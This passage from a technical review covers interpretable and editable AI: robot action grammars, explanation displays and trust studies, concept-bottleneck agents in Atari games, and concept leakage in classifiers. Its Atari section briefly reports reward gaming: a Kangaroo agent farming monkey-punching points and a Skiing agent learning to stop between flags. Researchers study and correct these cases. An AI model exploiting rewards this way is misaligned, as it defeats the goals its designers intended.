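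The grammar and the touch network did not differ significantly overall (P = 0.72). The grammar did slightly better on the bottle without a lock, and the touch network did better on the pinch-and-twist cap, where the robot has to feel whether it has gripped the right points. The grammar, which is the part of the system people can read, transferred better to new bottles. It worked about as well on them as on similar old ones, while the touch network did much worse. "Push, then twist" is still the right plan for a cap of another size, even though the forces are different.

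The researchers designed each of the robot's basic actions by hand and assumed that every human action had a robot equivalent. The grammar can put known actions into an order that nobody demonstrated, but it cannot discover a new action, so the robot could not open a bottle with a sliding catch.

### Which displays helped people

Edmonds and colleagues then tested whether people understood the robot better when they could see its internal state. They recruited 163 students and excluded 13 who failed a test of whether they understood the touch display. The remaining 150 were in five groups of 30. Everyone watched the same two videos, in which the robot opened a bottle once and failed to open it once. One group saw only the videos. The others also saw one of these:

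- a symbolic display, which showed the planned steps live as the robot worked;
- a touch display, which showed the gripper live, with its palm turning from green to red as the force increased;
- both live displays together;
- a short text after each video, which explained why the robot had succeeded or failed.

The researchers wrote the texts themselves, based on the robot's action plan. After the videos, participants rated how much they trusted the robot's ability to open a medicine bottle, on a scale from 0 to 100. They then watched a new run without any display. The video stopped after each action, and they chose the next action from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

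| Display | Average trust rating | Next actions predicted correctly, % |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7 | 48.1 |
| Symbolic | 81.9 | 64.1 |
| Touch | 75.7 | 54.1 |
| Symbolic and touch | 82.6 | 64.4 |
| Text summary | 70.1 | 59.3 |

The symbolic display increased trust and improved prediction, and adding the touch display made almost no difference. The touch display alone had no significant effect on either measure. The text improved prediction but not trust.

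The evidence is stronger for prediction than for trust. Five groups form ten pairs, and a strict correction for testing every pair would lower the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.005. The gains in prediction from the symbolic display (P = 0.004) and from both displays together (P = 0.002) would remain significant. The gains in trust (P = 0.027 and P = 0.019) and the gain in prediction from the text (P = 0.036) would not.

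Edmonds and colleagues suggest that an explanation should be symbolic and appear while the robot acts. That may be right, but the symbolic display and the text differed in detail and format as well as timing. Testing a live text commentary, or a graph shown after the video, would help separate the effects of these differences.

Their most interesting conclusion is that the components that lead people to trust a robot may differ from those that make it succeed. The touch network mattered most on the hardest bottle, yet the touch display did little to increase viewers' trust. They recommend that developers include components that people can follow as well as components that perform well. However, the experiment compared displays, and the touch display showed the network's input forces rather than its predictions. A list of the probabilities the network gave to push, twist and pull might have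 been more useful than a red palm.

People who saw only the symbolic display trusted the robot almost as much as people who saw both displays, even though they saw only half of what determined its actions. If the robot failed because the touch network misread a cap, the plan alone might not reveal the reason.

All the groups watched the same robot, so a trust rating of 82 is better founded than one of 72 only if it is closer to the robot's real success rate. The researchers did not make that comparison. They also used correct predictions as a measure of trust. This comes closer to measuring justified trust, but the new video showed a successful run, and participants only had to name the next action. Someone may know that a twist follows a push and still be unable to tell which bottles the robot will fail to open.

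Nobody edited the grammar in this experiment, although the robot's reliance on it suggests that edits would change its behaviour. Deleting a branch should be the most dependable edit, because any sequence outside the grammar has a probability of zero, whatever the touch readings. Changing a probability would be less predictable. If a user wants the robot in the invented example to push again, they might raise push from 0.1 to 0.3 and lower twist from 0.8 to 0.6. With the same touch readings factored in, twist would still have a probability of 0.60 and push only 0.38, so the robot would still twist. The user would have to raise push above 0.4 to change the action, and the graph doesn't show this threshold because it depends on the touch readings at that moment.

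### Comparing the robot's plan with a partner's

A robot that works with a person also needs some idea of what the person is about to do. Gao, Gong and colleagues (2020), in *Joint Mind Modeling for Explanation Generation in Complex Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks*, used and-or graphs for this in a cooking game, again with funding from DARPA's explainable AI program. The robot keeps one parse graph for its own plan for the team and another for the plan the person seems to be following, and it explains itself when the two differ.

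The underlying graph holds three kinds of knowledge. Temporal knowledge is the order of sub-tasks and actions, as in the bottle grammar. Spatial knowledge is where things are, such as the lettuce basket and the chopping board. Causal knowledge is the preconditions and effects of each basic action. For example, a heater turns on only if it is plugged in, and the room then gets warmer. With this information, the robot can rule out plans whose steps are in a plausible order but are impossible in the current kitchen.

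To make its own plan, the robot assigns each sub-task to itself or to the person so that the whole job finishes as early as possible. If three independent sub-tasks take 10, 6 and 5 seconds, one partner should do the longest while the other does the remaining two, and the team finishes in 11 seconds. The robot then has to work out which plan the person has in mind. It updates the probability of each candidate plan as the person moves:

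new P(plan) ∝ exp(−d / T) × λⁿ × old P(plan)

Here d is the difference between the path the person took and the path the plan would lead to, and the constant T controls how much d counts. The number of times the robot has already explained this plan is n, and λ is a constant greater than one, so each explanation raises the robot's estimate of how likely it is that the person is following the plan.

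Suppose the robot's plan requires the person to fetch a plate, but the person could also be going for more lettuce. The robot starts with a probability of 0.5 for each. The person's path differs from the plate route by 3 and from the lettuce route by 1, so with T = 1 the probability of the plate falls to 0.12. This is below the robot's threshold of 0.3, so it gives an explanation. The person's next movement fits both routes equally well, but with λ = 2 the plate's probability rises to 0.21, solely because of the explanation.

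The explanation states each partner's current goal and action and shows pictures of the scene before and after the action. If the person carries on with the lettuce anyway, the robot makes a new plan around that choice. Gao and colleagues set T and λ by hand. *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (Marfil, Bustos and Bandera, 2026), a review of how robots explain themselves, notes that the model was also adjusted by hand.

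In this system, the robot corrects the person. Gao and colleagues assume that the robot's graph contains everything the team needs to know, so the system treats any difference from the graph as the person's mistake. If the person has found a quicker way to make the salad and it isn't in the graph, the robot will explain the slower way. The person can make the robot replan by ignoring the advice, but cannot add the quicker way to the graph.

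In the user study, people worked with the robot to make two orders of apple juice, which took even a perfect player 62 basic actions. One group got no explanations, another got one whenever the player had done nothing for 9.3 seconds, and the third got one whenever the two plans differed. Of the 29 people recruited, the researchers dropped two from the group without explanations because they got lost and never finished, which left seven in that group and ten in each of the others. Dropping them probably made the group look faster than it was.

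| Measure | Overall difference between the three groups | Plan comparison against no explanations | Plan comparison against idle timer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for first order | p = 0.152 | p = 0.044 | p = 0.120 |
| Time for second order | p = 0.658 | – | – |
| How helpful the robot seemed | p = 0.019 | p = 0.023 | p < 0.01 |
| How efficient the team seemed | p = 0.029 | p < 0.01 | p = 0.026 |

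The study gives only weak support for the claim that comparing plans makes teams faster. Gao and colleagues treat the first order as confirmation, but the overall test was not significant. By the second order, people had learned the task and the explanations made no detectable difference. The comparison with the idle timer matters most for judging the graph, because both groups received explanations and only the timing rule differed. The difference in speed between those two groups could easily be chance. People rated the robot clearly more helpful when it compared plans, so in this study, too, ratings are not a reliable guide to performance.

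The cooking robot's sub-tasks are all known in advance, but a robot that has to take one object from a crowded table may need to move an unknown number of others first. *A Task and Motion Planning Framework Using Iteratively Deepened AND/OR Graph Networks* (Karami, Thomas and Mastrogiovanni, 2025) describes a planner that starts with a small graph for moving a single object. The nodes in this graph are conditions. For example, "object in hand" requires "gripper empty" and "object clear". If the target is still out of reach, the planner adds another copy of the graph for the next object, and continues until the robot can grasp the target. The effort of planning the steps grows almost in proportion to the number of copies. By comparison, a standard description of a table with six objects uses 13 yes-or-no facts, which allow 8,192 possible states. The planner was designed for efficiency, but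 a person could also use a graph like this to trace why the robot moved a particular cup.

### Game-playing agents and the wrong object in Pong

Reinforcement learning makes a readable policy harder to get, because the agent learns from rewards and nobody shows it a sensible sequence of steps. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, applied the bottleneck idea to nine Atari video games. Their agents choose actions in stages that a person can inspect:

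1. An object detector lists the objects on the screen, with properties such as position, size and colour.
2. Fixed formulas compute relations between the objects, such as the vertical distance between a ball and a paddle.
3. A small neural network learns from rewards which action to take for each set of relations.
4. An algorithm converts this network into a decision tree, which chooses an action through a series of yes-or-no tests.

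In a skiing game, for example, the tree steers right when the skier is more than 15 pixels from the left flag. Removing explicit relations such as this distance made the trees do worse in six games but the neural networks do worse in only one, because a network can compute a distance from two objects' positions.

In Pong, each player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. The agent played well, but its tree showed that it chose its moves mainly from the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. The game's built-in opponent follows the ball with a short delay, so the height of its paddle closely indicates the height of the ball. Delfosse and colleagues measured a correlation of 99.6% between the two. The ball also flickers on the screen, which probably made the opponent's paddle the more reliable signal.

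To check this reading of the tree, the researchers made the opponent invisible but left it in play. The agent's score fell to about the level of random play, as did the score of an opaque agent that worked directly from the screen. Importance maps, which highlight the parts of an image that affect a network's output, had marked the ball and both paddles as relevant for the opaque agent, so someone looking at the maps would have assumed that it was watching the ball.

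The researchers fixed this by removing the opponent from the list of objects and training a separate agent, rather than changing the finished model. The new agent could play both the normal game and the version with the invisible opponent. The researchers also removed colours and several relations they thought unnecessary, so the two agents differ in other ways as well.

The next table gives average game scores over three training runs. The researchers adjusted the "guided" agents by removing concepts and, in some games, adding rewards. Higher scores are better, including in skiing, where all scores are negative.

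| Game | Readable, unguided | Readable, guided | Opaque | Random play | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 17.2 | 17.5 | 16.4 | −20.7 | 14.6 |
| Kangaroo | 2,777 | 4,050 | 790 | 52 | 3,035 |
| Skiing | −23,004 | −6,530 | −23,004 | −17,098 | −4,336 |
| Boxing | 97.1 | 69.0 | 90.3 | 0.1 | 4.3 |

The problem is not visible in the Pong scores. All three agents beat the human score, and the correction made almost no difference in the normal game.

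In Kangaroo, the fault was in the game's rewards. The player is supposed to climb to the top floor and rescue a baby kangaroo, but punching monkeys on the ground floor earns more points, so the unguided agent stayed there. Delfosse and colleagues used the named objects to write an extra reward for moving towards the baby, and the guided agent then completed the level every time.

Such a correction can go wrong, as it did in the game Skiing. The game rewards passing between pairs of flags only at the end of a run, so the agent has trouble working out which moves helped. The researchers first added a reward based on the skier's distance from the next two flags, but the agent learned to stop between them and stay there. Adding a reward for speed solved this. Readable concepts made the rewards easy to write, but the researchers still had to watch the agent play to find out what behavior the rewards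 encouraged.

Guidance made the boxing agent worse, which shows that an expert can misjudge which concepts an agent needs. Among other things, the researchers had removed each object's previous position, which may have made it harder for the agent to tell how the opponent was moving.

The experiment favoured the readable agents in two ways. First, they got nearly perfect lists of objects from the game's memory, whereas the opaque agents had to find the objects on the screen. In a test with simulated detection errors, agents that kept the neural network instead of the tree learned about as well as they did without the errors in every game except Kangaroo. Second, the scores in the table come from a version of the games that sometimes repeats the previous action at random. Opaque agents scored only 790 in Kangaroo on this version, but 13,297 on an older one. Delfosse and colleagues do not report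 the readable agents' scores on the older version.

A decision tree is readable only if it is small enough. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) observe that trees made from trained policies are often too complex for people to understand. Their method simplifies a tree in small steps and reruns the policy to check how each candidate edit affects performance. It keeps a record of the edits, so a person can see how the smaller tree came from the original.

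Someone also has to choose the concepts. *CDE* (2025) notes that earlier concept-based agents, including those of Delfosse and colleagues, need predefined concepts that may differ from one environment to the next. *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents algorithms that choose yes-or-no concepts automatically, to reduce this manual work.

An agent can also find its own concepts, but they may not have names. *Prism* (2026) describes an agent for the board game Go that assigns every position to a numbered concept before choosing a move. It won every game against GnuGo, a standard Go program. The researchers then disabled one concept at a time by making the agent play random legal moves whenever that concept applied. Concept 16 applied in 15.4% of positions, and disabling it cut the win rate to 51.8%. Concept 47 applied in 33.0% of positions, but disabling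 it lowered the win rate by only 9.4 percentage points. This shows that the agent depends heavily on concept 16. A player who wanted to correct the agent would still have to work out what concept 16 means.

### Driving and robot manipulation

Researchers have begun to apply concept bottlenecks to robots that handle household objects. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) reports a test on LIBERO-90, a collection of robot manipulation tasks. The concepts included objects, such as bowls and wine glasses, and states, such as "grasped". The model predicted whether each concept was present with an average accuracy of 91.9%, although many of the objects were small or partly hidden. This is encouraging, but average accuracy can be misleading when some concepts are rare. For example, a detector that never reports a wine glass would be right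 95% of the time if only 5% of images contained one.

The robot policy in *HiMaCon* (2025) predicts concepts alongside its actions but does not use them to choose those actions, so editing a concept would not change what the robot does. Koh and colleagues' most accurate bird classifier has the same limitation.

Other robots write out their reasoning in ordinary language before they move, so a person could step in and edit it. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) warns that editing this text corrects the robot only if the actions that follow depend on the text's content. An attacker who controls the robot's software could also replace the text.

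Much recent work on driving tries to interpret opaque models after training. *Driving the Wrong Way* (2026) links the concepts inside driving models to their predictions, and finds that the models often rely on correlations that do not reflect cause and effect, the same problem as in Pong. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2024) describes a network added to the opaque planner of a real self-driving car to explain its behaviour in familiar concepts. With these explanations, the person behind the wheel could better predict what the car would do.

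*What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) tests whether changing a model's prediction about a neighbouring car also changes the plan for its own car. The researchers found the direction in the model's internal values that corresponds to, for example, the neighbour slowing down, added it to those values, and used a probe to read the plan. The plan changed in 36 of 59 cases for one model, 37 of 58 for another and 40 of 64 for a third, or a little over 60% each time. The probe found no change in the other cases, so a driver who corrected the model's prediction about the neighbouring car could not have relied on the plan to change.

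## Checking that each concept means what its name says

A concept bottleneck model can get every concept and every answer right and still use its concepts in a way that no reader would guess. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) compared two such models on computer-generated pictures of coloured shapes. Both were trained jointly, with a weight of 0.1 on the concepts in one and 0.01 in the other, and both scored 100% on concepts and on answers. The researchers then replaced every predicted concept value with the true one, so that 0.8, for example, became 1. The model with a weight of 0.1 stayed at 100%, but the accuracy of the other fell to about 33%, even though its concepts had already been right.

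Accurate answers are even weaker evidence than accurate concepts, because a classifier can answer accurately using randomly chosen concepts. Users may also notice wrong concepts, which Bogani and colleagues suggest can reduce people's trust in a model.

### Extra information in a concept's value

The model that failed had come to rely on leakage, which is information in a concept's value that helps predict the answer but is not part of the concept's meaning. Suppose a classifier has to separate song sparrows from Savannah sparrows. The two are equally common and both have striped chests. The detector gives "striped chest" a value of 0.61 for every song sparrow and 0.64 for every Savannah sparrow. Both values mean "probably striped", and both round to the correct value, 1. But the label predictor can use this rule:

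P(Savannah) = 1 / (1 + exp(−400 · (value − 0.625)))

The probability of a Savannah sparrow is 0.002 when the value for stripes is 0.61 and 0.998 when it is 0.64, so the second decimal place encodes the species. A photographer looks at a song sparrow, sees obvious stripes and changes 0.61 to 1. The new value is true, but it raises the probability of a Savannah sparrow to almost 1 and makes a correct classification wrong.

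Joint training encourages this leak because it barely raises the concept loss. If the detector gave every bird 0.625, its average concept loss would be 0.4700. Splitting the values into 0.61 and 0.64 would raise that loss only to 0.4703 but cut the loss on the answer from 0.69 to nearly zero. Sequential training does not reward the detector for separating the species, but the stripes may happen to be slightly clearer on Savannah sparrows, and the label predictor can use that difference. According to *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022), researchers demonstrated leakage in joint training in 2021 and then in sequential training. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) attributes leakage to soft values.

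Two other faults can look like leakage. A detector may rely on a correlated cue, such as a grassy background or a brown back that usually goes with a striped chest. Its values are then right on ordinary photographs but wrong whenever the cue appears without the stripes. The other possible fault is incorrect labels, which can remain after the majority vote on the bird data.

Each of these faults needs a different repair. Fixing leakage requires changing the training or the form of the concept values. A detector that relies on a correlated cue needs images in which the cue and the concept occur separately. If the labels are wrong, people need to look at the images again. Adding more images of the same kind, labelled in the same way, is unlikely to fix any of these faults.

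### Five tests

A developer can look for the faults in this order:

1. Score the predicted concepts against annotations that people have checked.
2. Round the soft values to 0 or 1 and see how much accuracy the answers lose.
3. Find out whether the concept values predict the answer better than the true concepts could.
4. Change the region of the image that carries the concept and see whether the value follows.
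5. Repeat the tests on data that break the usual correlations.

**Checked annotations.** A dataset's own labels are often not good enough for this test. *Measuring What Matters* reviews the ten datasets used most often in 123 papers on concept bottleneck models. Six have noisy concept labels, five have missing concept labels and eight include subjective concepts. The bird data, which 72 of the papers use, have all these problems. A developer therefore needs people to re-examine at least a sample of images, recording "not visible" where a branch hides the chest. Checking annotations is the only one of the five tests that directly exposes wrong labels. It cannot detect the leak in the sparrow example, because 0.61 and 0.64 both count as correct.

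**Soft and hard values.** If a model loses much of its accuracy when its soft values are replaced with hard ones, its label predictor was relying partly on the decimals. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026) compares bird classifiers trained with each kind of value. With joint training, soft values gave the right species for 70.8% of birds and hard values for 65.0%. With independent training, they gave the right species for 63.9% and 64.4% respectively. Soft values therefore helped only when the detector and the label predictor trained together, which is what leakage would produce. The 5.8-point gap is only a rough guide to leakage, because some of it may come from real uncertainty about the concepts, and hard values also make joint training more difficult.

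**Predicting too well.** *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures leakage as

Λ = max(accuracy of the model − best accuracy possible with the true concepts, 0)

In the sparrow example, the true value is 1 for both species, so knowing only the true concept allows at most 50% accuracy. The model gets 100%, so Λ is 0.5. This measure is easy to understand, but it fails on the standard bird data. After the majority vote, each species has its own combination of the 112 attributes, so the true concepts allow 100% accuracy and Λ is zero however much the model leaks.

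Debole and colleagues avoid this problem by testing only some of the concepts. They rank the concepts by how closely their true values correlate with the answer, and start with the least related. They train one simple classifier on the true values of these concepts and another on the predicted values. If the second classifier predicts the answer better, the predicted values must contain extra information. In their example, a model encodes a basketball team's name in its value for "young" and uses it to help recognise a man.

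Parisini and colleagues score each concept separately:

leakage of concept i = max(0, [I(predicted value; answer) − I(true value; answer)] / H(answer))

I is mutual information and H is entropy. In the sparrow example, the true value carries no information about the species, the predicted value carries one bit, and the entropy of the species is one bit. The leakage is therefore 1, the highest possible score, even though every concept prediction is correct. A similar score measures how much extra information each value carries about the other concepts.

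To test whether their leakage score predicts lost accuracy, Parisini and colleagues trained models with different concept weights, gave each model the true concept values, and measured how much accuracy it lost to leakage. The correlation between this loss and the score was 0.72 on the birds and 0.49 on photographs of skin lesions. An older measure, the Oracle Impurity Score, uses small neural networks to predict each concept from the values of the others. Its correlations were 0.44 and −0.06, neither statistically significant.

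The newer score also has weaknesses. On artificial data, its correlation with the loss ranged from 0.75 to 0.84 when the true concepts were largely unrelated, but from 0.54 to 0.79 when they overlapped more, as real concepts usually do. It also examines one value at a time, so it could miss a species encoded in the difference between two values. All such scores are estimates, which can depend on how they are computed. In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) tested another information-based measure, mainly on synthetic data, and found that its stability depended on the type of classifier used to compute it.

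Developers can test a concept by editing the image. Pasting a plain chest over a striped one should lower the value for stripes, while changing the background should leave it the same. Developers need to try both edits because a detector that reacts to any change would pass the first. The lipstick classifier described earlier failed this kind of test, since covering the mouth barely changed its score.

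Much of the evidence on bottleneck models comes from less direct checks. Galliamov and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which Margeloiu and colleagues used importance maps and found that concepts often did not depend on meaningful parts of the input, regardless of the training scheme. Such maps can mislead, as the one for the Pong agent did.

*Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025) checks concepts at points people had marked on images, such as a bird's wing. For a point on a wing, the researchers took the ten stored concept patterns most similar to the image there and checked whether any belonged to a concept with "wing" in its name. A high proportion of points passed. The test is lenient because it allows ten matches per point, although it also rejects some good matches, such as "solid orange feather" for a wing. The result shows that the model's features are roughly in the right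 place, but not that the value for "yellow wing" would change if the wing turned black.

One way to check a concept is to break its correlation with other features, such as the background. Koh and colleagues' experiment with shuffled backgrounds is a partial example. They measured errors in predicting the species, but they could also have reported the error in each concept before and after the shuffle. A large rise in the error for "striped chest" would have shown that its detector relied on the background.

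Artificial data make this test cleaner because researchers know every true concept, so they can tell whether an error comes from the detector or the label. *Measuring What Matters* describes a set of 7,680 fictional robots with nine body parts, each with two basic forms. Researchers choose how often each robot appears and which parts determine its type. They could, for example, train a detector on robots whose square heads always come with pointed feet, then test it on robots with square heads and flat feet.

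### Stricter bottlenecks

Developers can reduce leakage by giving the concepts more weight in joint training, but only up to a point. Parisini and colleagues found that leakage fell as the weight rose and then levelled off above zero. At weights above about 10, the models learned the answers poorly or began to leak more.

Leakage also depends on the rest of the design. Removing a significant share of the concepts increased it in 14 of the 15 kinds of model tested, and using a label predictor too simple for the task increased it in seven of nine. For example, a linear label predictor cannot express the rule that exactly one of two valves must be open, so joint training rewards the detector for encoding the verdict itself in one valve's value.

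Hard values with independent training prevent leakage by construction, because the detector never learns from the answers and the label predictor receives only zeros and ones. In Parisini and colleagues' tests, such models had leakage scores close to zero. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes rounding as an ad hoc information bottleneck, since each concept can then carry at most one bit. Rounding without independent training is less safe. Identifying one of 200 species takes only about 7.6 bits, and 112 hard values can hold 112 bits, so a jointly trained detector could flip a few unimportant concepts to mark the species. These flips would count as concept errors, so they would be easier to find than a difference in the second decimal place.

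Galliamov and colleagues tried to limit the information without rounding. Their method aims to maximise

I(Z; C) + I(C; Y) − β · I(X; C)

Here X is the image, Z the network's internal features, C the predicted concepts and Y the answer. The method rewards concept values that retain information from the features and predict the answer, and penalises them for carrying information about the image. In one of the two versions they tested, training minimises a loss that, apart from a constant, is

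concept error + answer error + β · I(X; C)

The table gives their results on birds for this version. The impurity score is the older measure that Parisini and colleagues criticise, and lower scores are better. IntCEM is a concept embedding model trained to respond well to corrections.

| Bird classifier | Species correct, % | With penalty | Impurity score | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard values, independent training | 64.4 | 69.1 | 3.77 | 3.69 |
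| Soft values, joint training | 70.8 | 72.6 | 4.69 | 2.00 |
| IntCEM | 75.9 | 77.3 | 8.74 | 6.07 |

The penalty made every bird classifier tested more accurate, which is unusual for a restriction. On AwA2, a set of animal photographs, it raised accuracy for four of the seven models and lowered it for three, never by more than half a percentage point. The paper's claim that the penalised models "consistently outperform" the originals is therefore too strong for AwA2.

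The evidence that the penalty reduces leakage is harder to interpret. According to Parisini and colleagues, a model with hard values and independent training cannot leak, yet its impurity score is 3.77. The soft model with the penalty scores lower, at 2.00, so something other than leakage must account for part of the impurity score. Measuring these models again with the newer scores would help show whether the penalty reduces leakage.

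It is also unclear how the penalty works. Galliamov and colleagues tried six values of β, got inconclusive results and settled on 0.5. The penalty is meant to reduce how much information the concepts carry about the image, but they estimated that the concepts in some ordinary models carried less than those in the penalised ones.

The formula can fail to remove leakage. In the sparrow example, the leak adds one bit of information about the image and removes one bit of uncertainty about the answer. With β at 0.5, the penalty for the leak is half as large as the reward, so training would keep it. The penalty works best against image details that don't help predict the answer, which by definition excludes leakage. Missing concepts also had a much larger effect than the penalty. When the researchers removed the most predictive half of the bird concepts, the soft model's impurity score rose from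 4.69 to 16.29, and the penalty brought it down only to 13.23.

### Prototypes that show what a concept stands for

None of these restrictions tells a reader whether the detector for stripes is looking at stripes. Colamonaco, Debot and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment*, make this visible by tying concepts to pictures. Their model divides an image into parts and compares each part with a set of learned prototypes, which are themselves small pictures. Each prototype has a list of concepts, and the image part takes its concepts from the prototypes it most resembles. The model then rounds them and computes the answer. If only two prototypes are marked "blue", the meaning of "blue" in the model is

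blue = (looks like prototype 1) or (looks like prototype 2)

A person can go through the table of prototypes and check whether each picture shows the concepts listed beside it. Halfway through training, the method replaces each prototype with the closest real image part. It also recomputes each prototype's internal values from its picture, so those values cannot contain anything the picture does not show. The model blanks out everything outside a part before examining it, so the background cannot affect that part's concepts.

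The prototype model lost little accuracy compared with an ordinary bottleneck model. The two did equally well on pairs of coloured handwritten digits. On photographs of celebrities, the prototype model was 2.8 percentage points less accurate on concepts and 1.0 point less accurate on the answers.

Colamonaco and colleagues also showed that prototypes can expose wrong labels. They trained the model on digits with noisy concept labels, and some prototypes were wrong, such as a picture of one digit with another digit's name beside it. Deleting the wrong prototypes raised concept accuracy on clean test data from 92.9% to 96.9%. Correcting their labels raised it from 92.8% to 97.8%. Digits are easy to check at a glance, but a radiologist would need longer to judge whether a patch of X-ray shows hardened bone.

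The method is weakest on the bird photographs, where the researchers treated each whole photograph as a single part. The prototype for "striped chest" is therefore a picture of an entire bird, perhaps with grass behind it, and the table doesn't show whether the match depends on the chest or the grass. Even with smaller parts, a neural network measures how similar two patches are, and it may give them a high score for reasons that a person would not accept. Adding prototypes makes the model more accurate but gives people more to check.

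### Whether leakage is always a fault

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that trying to remove all leakage is a mistake, because lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete. A strict bottleneck discards any information in the image that the list omits. For example, a model cannot reliably recognise reptiles if "scales" is not on the list.

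He tested this on the bird data with 22 of the 112 attributes. An independently trained bottleneck model identified 47.6% of the birds. A hybrid model that gave the label predictor 500 unnamed values as well as the 22 concepts identified 73.3%. The two models detected the concepts almost equally well.

The hybrid also responded well to corrections, which such models often fail to do. Espinosa Zarlenga achieved this by adding a term to the training loss:

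L_int = average error in the answer after setting every concept to its true value

This term trains the label predictor to rely on the concepts for what they can provide and on the unnamed values for the rest. He calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. First, the hidden information as a whole must make up for what the concept list lacks. Second, the information about each concept must sit in the part of the model that a correction changes, so that a correction replaces it without destroying anything else. The extra term directly encourages only the first condition. He hypothesizes that the second follows because networks tend to learn the simplest solution.

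To see whether the hybrid used concepts sensibly, he compared the five largest weights for each species in the hybrid and in the strict model. On average, 4.31 of the five were the same, about as many as in two strict models trained from different random starting points (4.45). Without the extra term, only 2.01 were the same. The comparison is clever, but it ignores the combined effect of the small weights. Five hundred unnamed values with small weights can together easily outweigh five concepts with large ones. The hybrid's lead of almost 26 percentage points suggests that, for at least a quarter of the birds, the correct answer depended on something the reader could not see.

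Parisini and colleagues take the opposite view. They describe a model that recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not one of the concepts. If the model encodes signs of spread in the value for tumour grade, a doctor who corrects the grade also changes that information without knowing it. Parisini and colleagues conclude that when the concepts are not sufficient and no more are available, developers should not use a concept-based model for that task. They also warn that a model may rely so heavily on unnamed values that its concepts barely affect its output.

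The two sides disagree partly about what "leakage" means. Espinosa Zarlenga applies the word to the hybrid's 500 unnamed values, although these are separate from the concepts and nobody has to mistake them for stripes. In the sparrow and biopsy examples, the leaked information is inside a named value, where a correction overwrites it. Such leaks fail his second condition, so the two sides agree about them. A separate set of unnamed values is easier to defend, as long as the user knows it is there.

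Leakage can also produce good responses to correction, so such responses do not settle the dispute. Some training schemes for concept embedding models repeatedly select whichever of a concept's two vectors, "present" or "absent", matches the true value. Parisini and colleagues found that the matching vector can come to carry more information about the answer than the other. A correction then helps because it selects the more informative vector, regardless of what the label predictor has learned about stripes. They found this effect on the bird dataset and one artificial dataset, but not on three others.

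Those who defend leakage therefore need to show how much each answer depends on unnamed information. They could replace the unnamed values with their averages and report how often the answer changes. They also need results on images unlike the training data, since Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leakage may make corrections fail on such images. He treats reliance on misleading correlations as a general weakness of neural networks and does not try to rebut that concern, but a doctor using the model would still face the problem.

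Eliminating leakage can leave a bird classifier wrong more than half the time. People who want to eliminate it therefore need to show that leakage still does harm after training with a term such as L_int, and that the missing concepts can be added with reasonable effort.

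## Correcting concepts in a single case and for good

A correction reaches the answer through the label predictor, so its effect depends on the concept's weight and on all the values that stay as they were. Take an invented classifier that separates song sparrows from chipping sparrows using a striped chest (a), a reddish cap (b) and a rounded tail (c). The cap is typical of chipping sparrows, so it has a negative weight:

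score = −1 + 3a − 2b + c

P(song sparrow) = 1 / (1 + exp(−score))

For one photograph, the detector gives a = 0.2, b = 0.6 and c = 0.9. The score is −1 + 0.6 − 1.2 + 0.9 = −0.7 and the probability is 0.33, so the classifier predicts "chipping sparrow". The photographer sees stripes and sets a to 1. The score rises to −1 + 3 − 1.2 + 0.9 = 1.7 and the probability to 0.85, and the prediction changes to "song sparrow".

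Suppose instead the bird is a chipping sparrow and the stripes are shadows from a twig. The classifier's first answer was right, and the same edit changes it to a wrong one. The classifier also assigns a higher probability to the wrong answer (0.85) than it did to the right one (0.67). If the photographer had entered the true value for stripes, 0, the probability of a song sparrow would only have fallen from 0.33 to 0.21.

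Part of the damage comes from treating the person as infallible, as a standard intervention does when it enters 1 for a report of stripes. Suppose that 20 of every 100 birds with a value of 0.2 have stripes, and that the photographer is right 80% of the time, whatever the detector's output. The photographer reports stripes on 16 of the 20 striped birds, but also on 16 of the 80 plain ones. A report of stripes is then right only half the time, so the best value to enter is 0.5, which gives a probability of 0.55.

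Even a true correction can make the answer wrong if other values are still wrong. In winter a chipping sparrow may lack the reddish cap. If it has no stripes or rounded tail either, the three true values give a score of −1 and the right answer. But if the photographer corrects only the cap, the score becomes 0.5 and the answer changes to "song sparrow", because the detector's mistake about the cap had been offsetting its mistake about the tail.

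### Choosing which concept to ask about

Checking every concept would avoid that problem, but few people will check 112 of them for each bird. A system can instead ask about the concepts most worth checking. *Measuring What Matters* uses a rule from Joren and colleagues that combines the detector's uncertainty, the effect on the answer and the cost of asking:

priority of concept k = q(1 − q) × |P(answer if k = 1) − P(answer if k = 0)| / cost

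Here q is the detector's probability for the concept. The term q(1 − q) is largest when q is 0.5 and falls to zero when the detector is certain. For the sparrow, with equal costs, the rule gives these priorities:

| Concept | q(1 − q) | Effect on probability | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Striped chest | 0.16 | 0.63 | 0.101 |
| Reddish cap | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.106 |
| Rounded tail | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.017 |

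The cap has the highest priority by a small margin, although the stripes have a larger weight. If a leaf covers part of the head and the cap takes twice as long to check, the cap's priority halves to 0.053 and the system should ask about the stripes first. After each reply, the system recomputes the answer and the remaining priorities.

When only the final decision matters, *Measuring What Matters* uses the chance that a reply will change that decision. A reply about the cap would change it only if there is no cap, which has a probability of 0.4. The chance is 0.2 for the stripes and zero for the tail. The benchmark requests a correction only when the chance is above 0.2, so here it would request one only for the cap.

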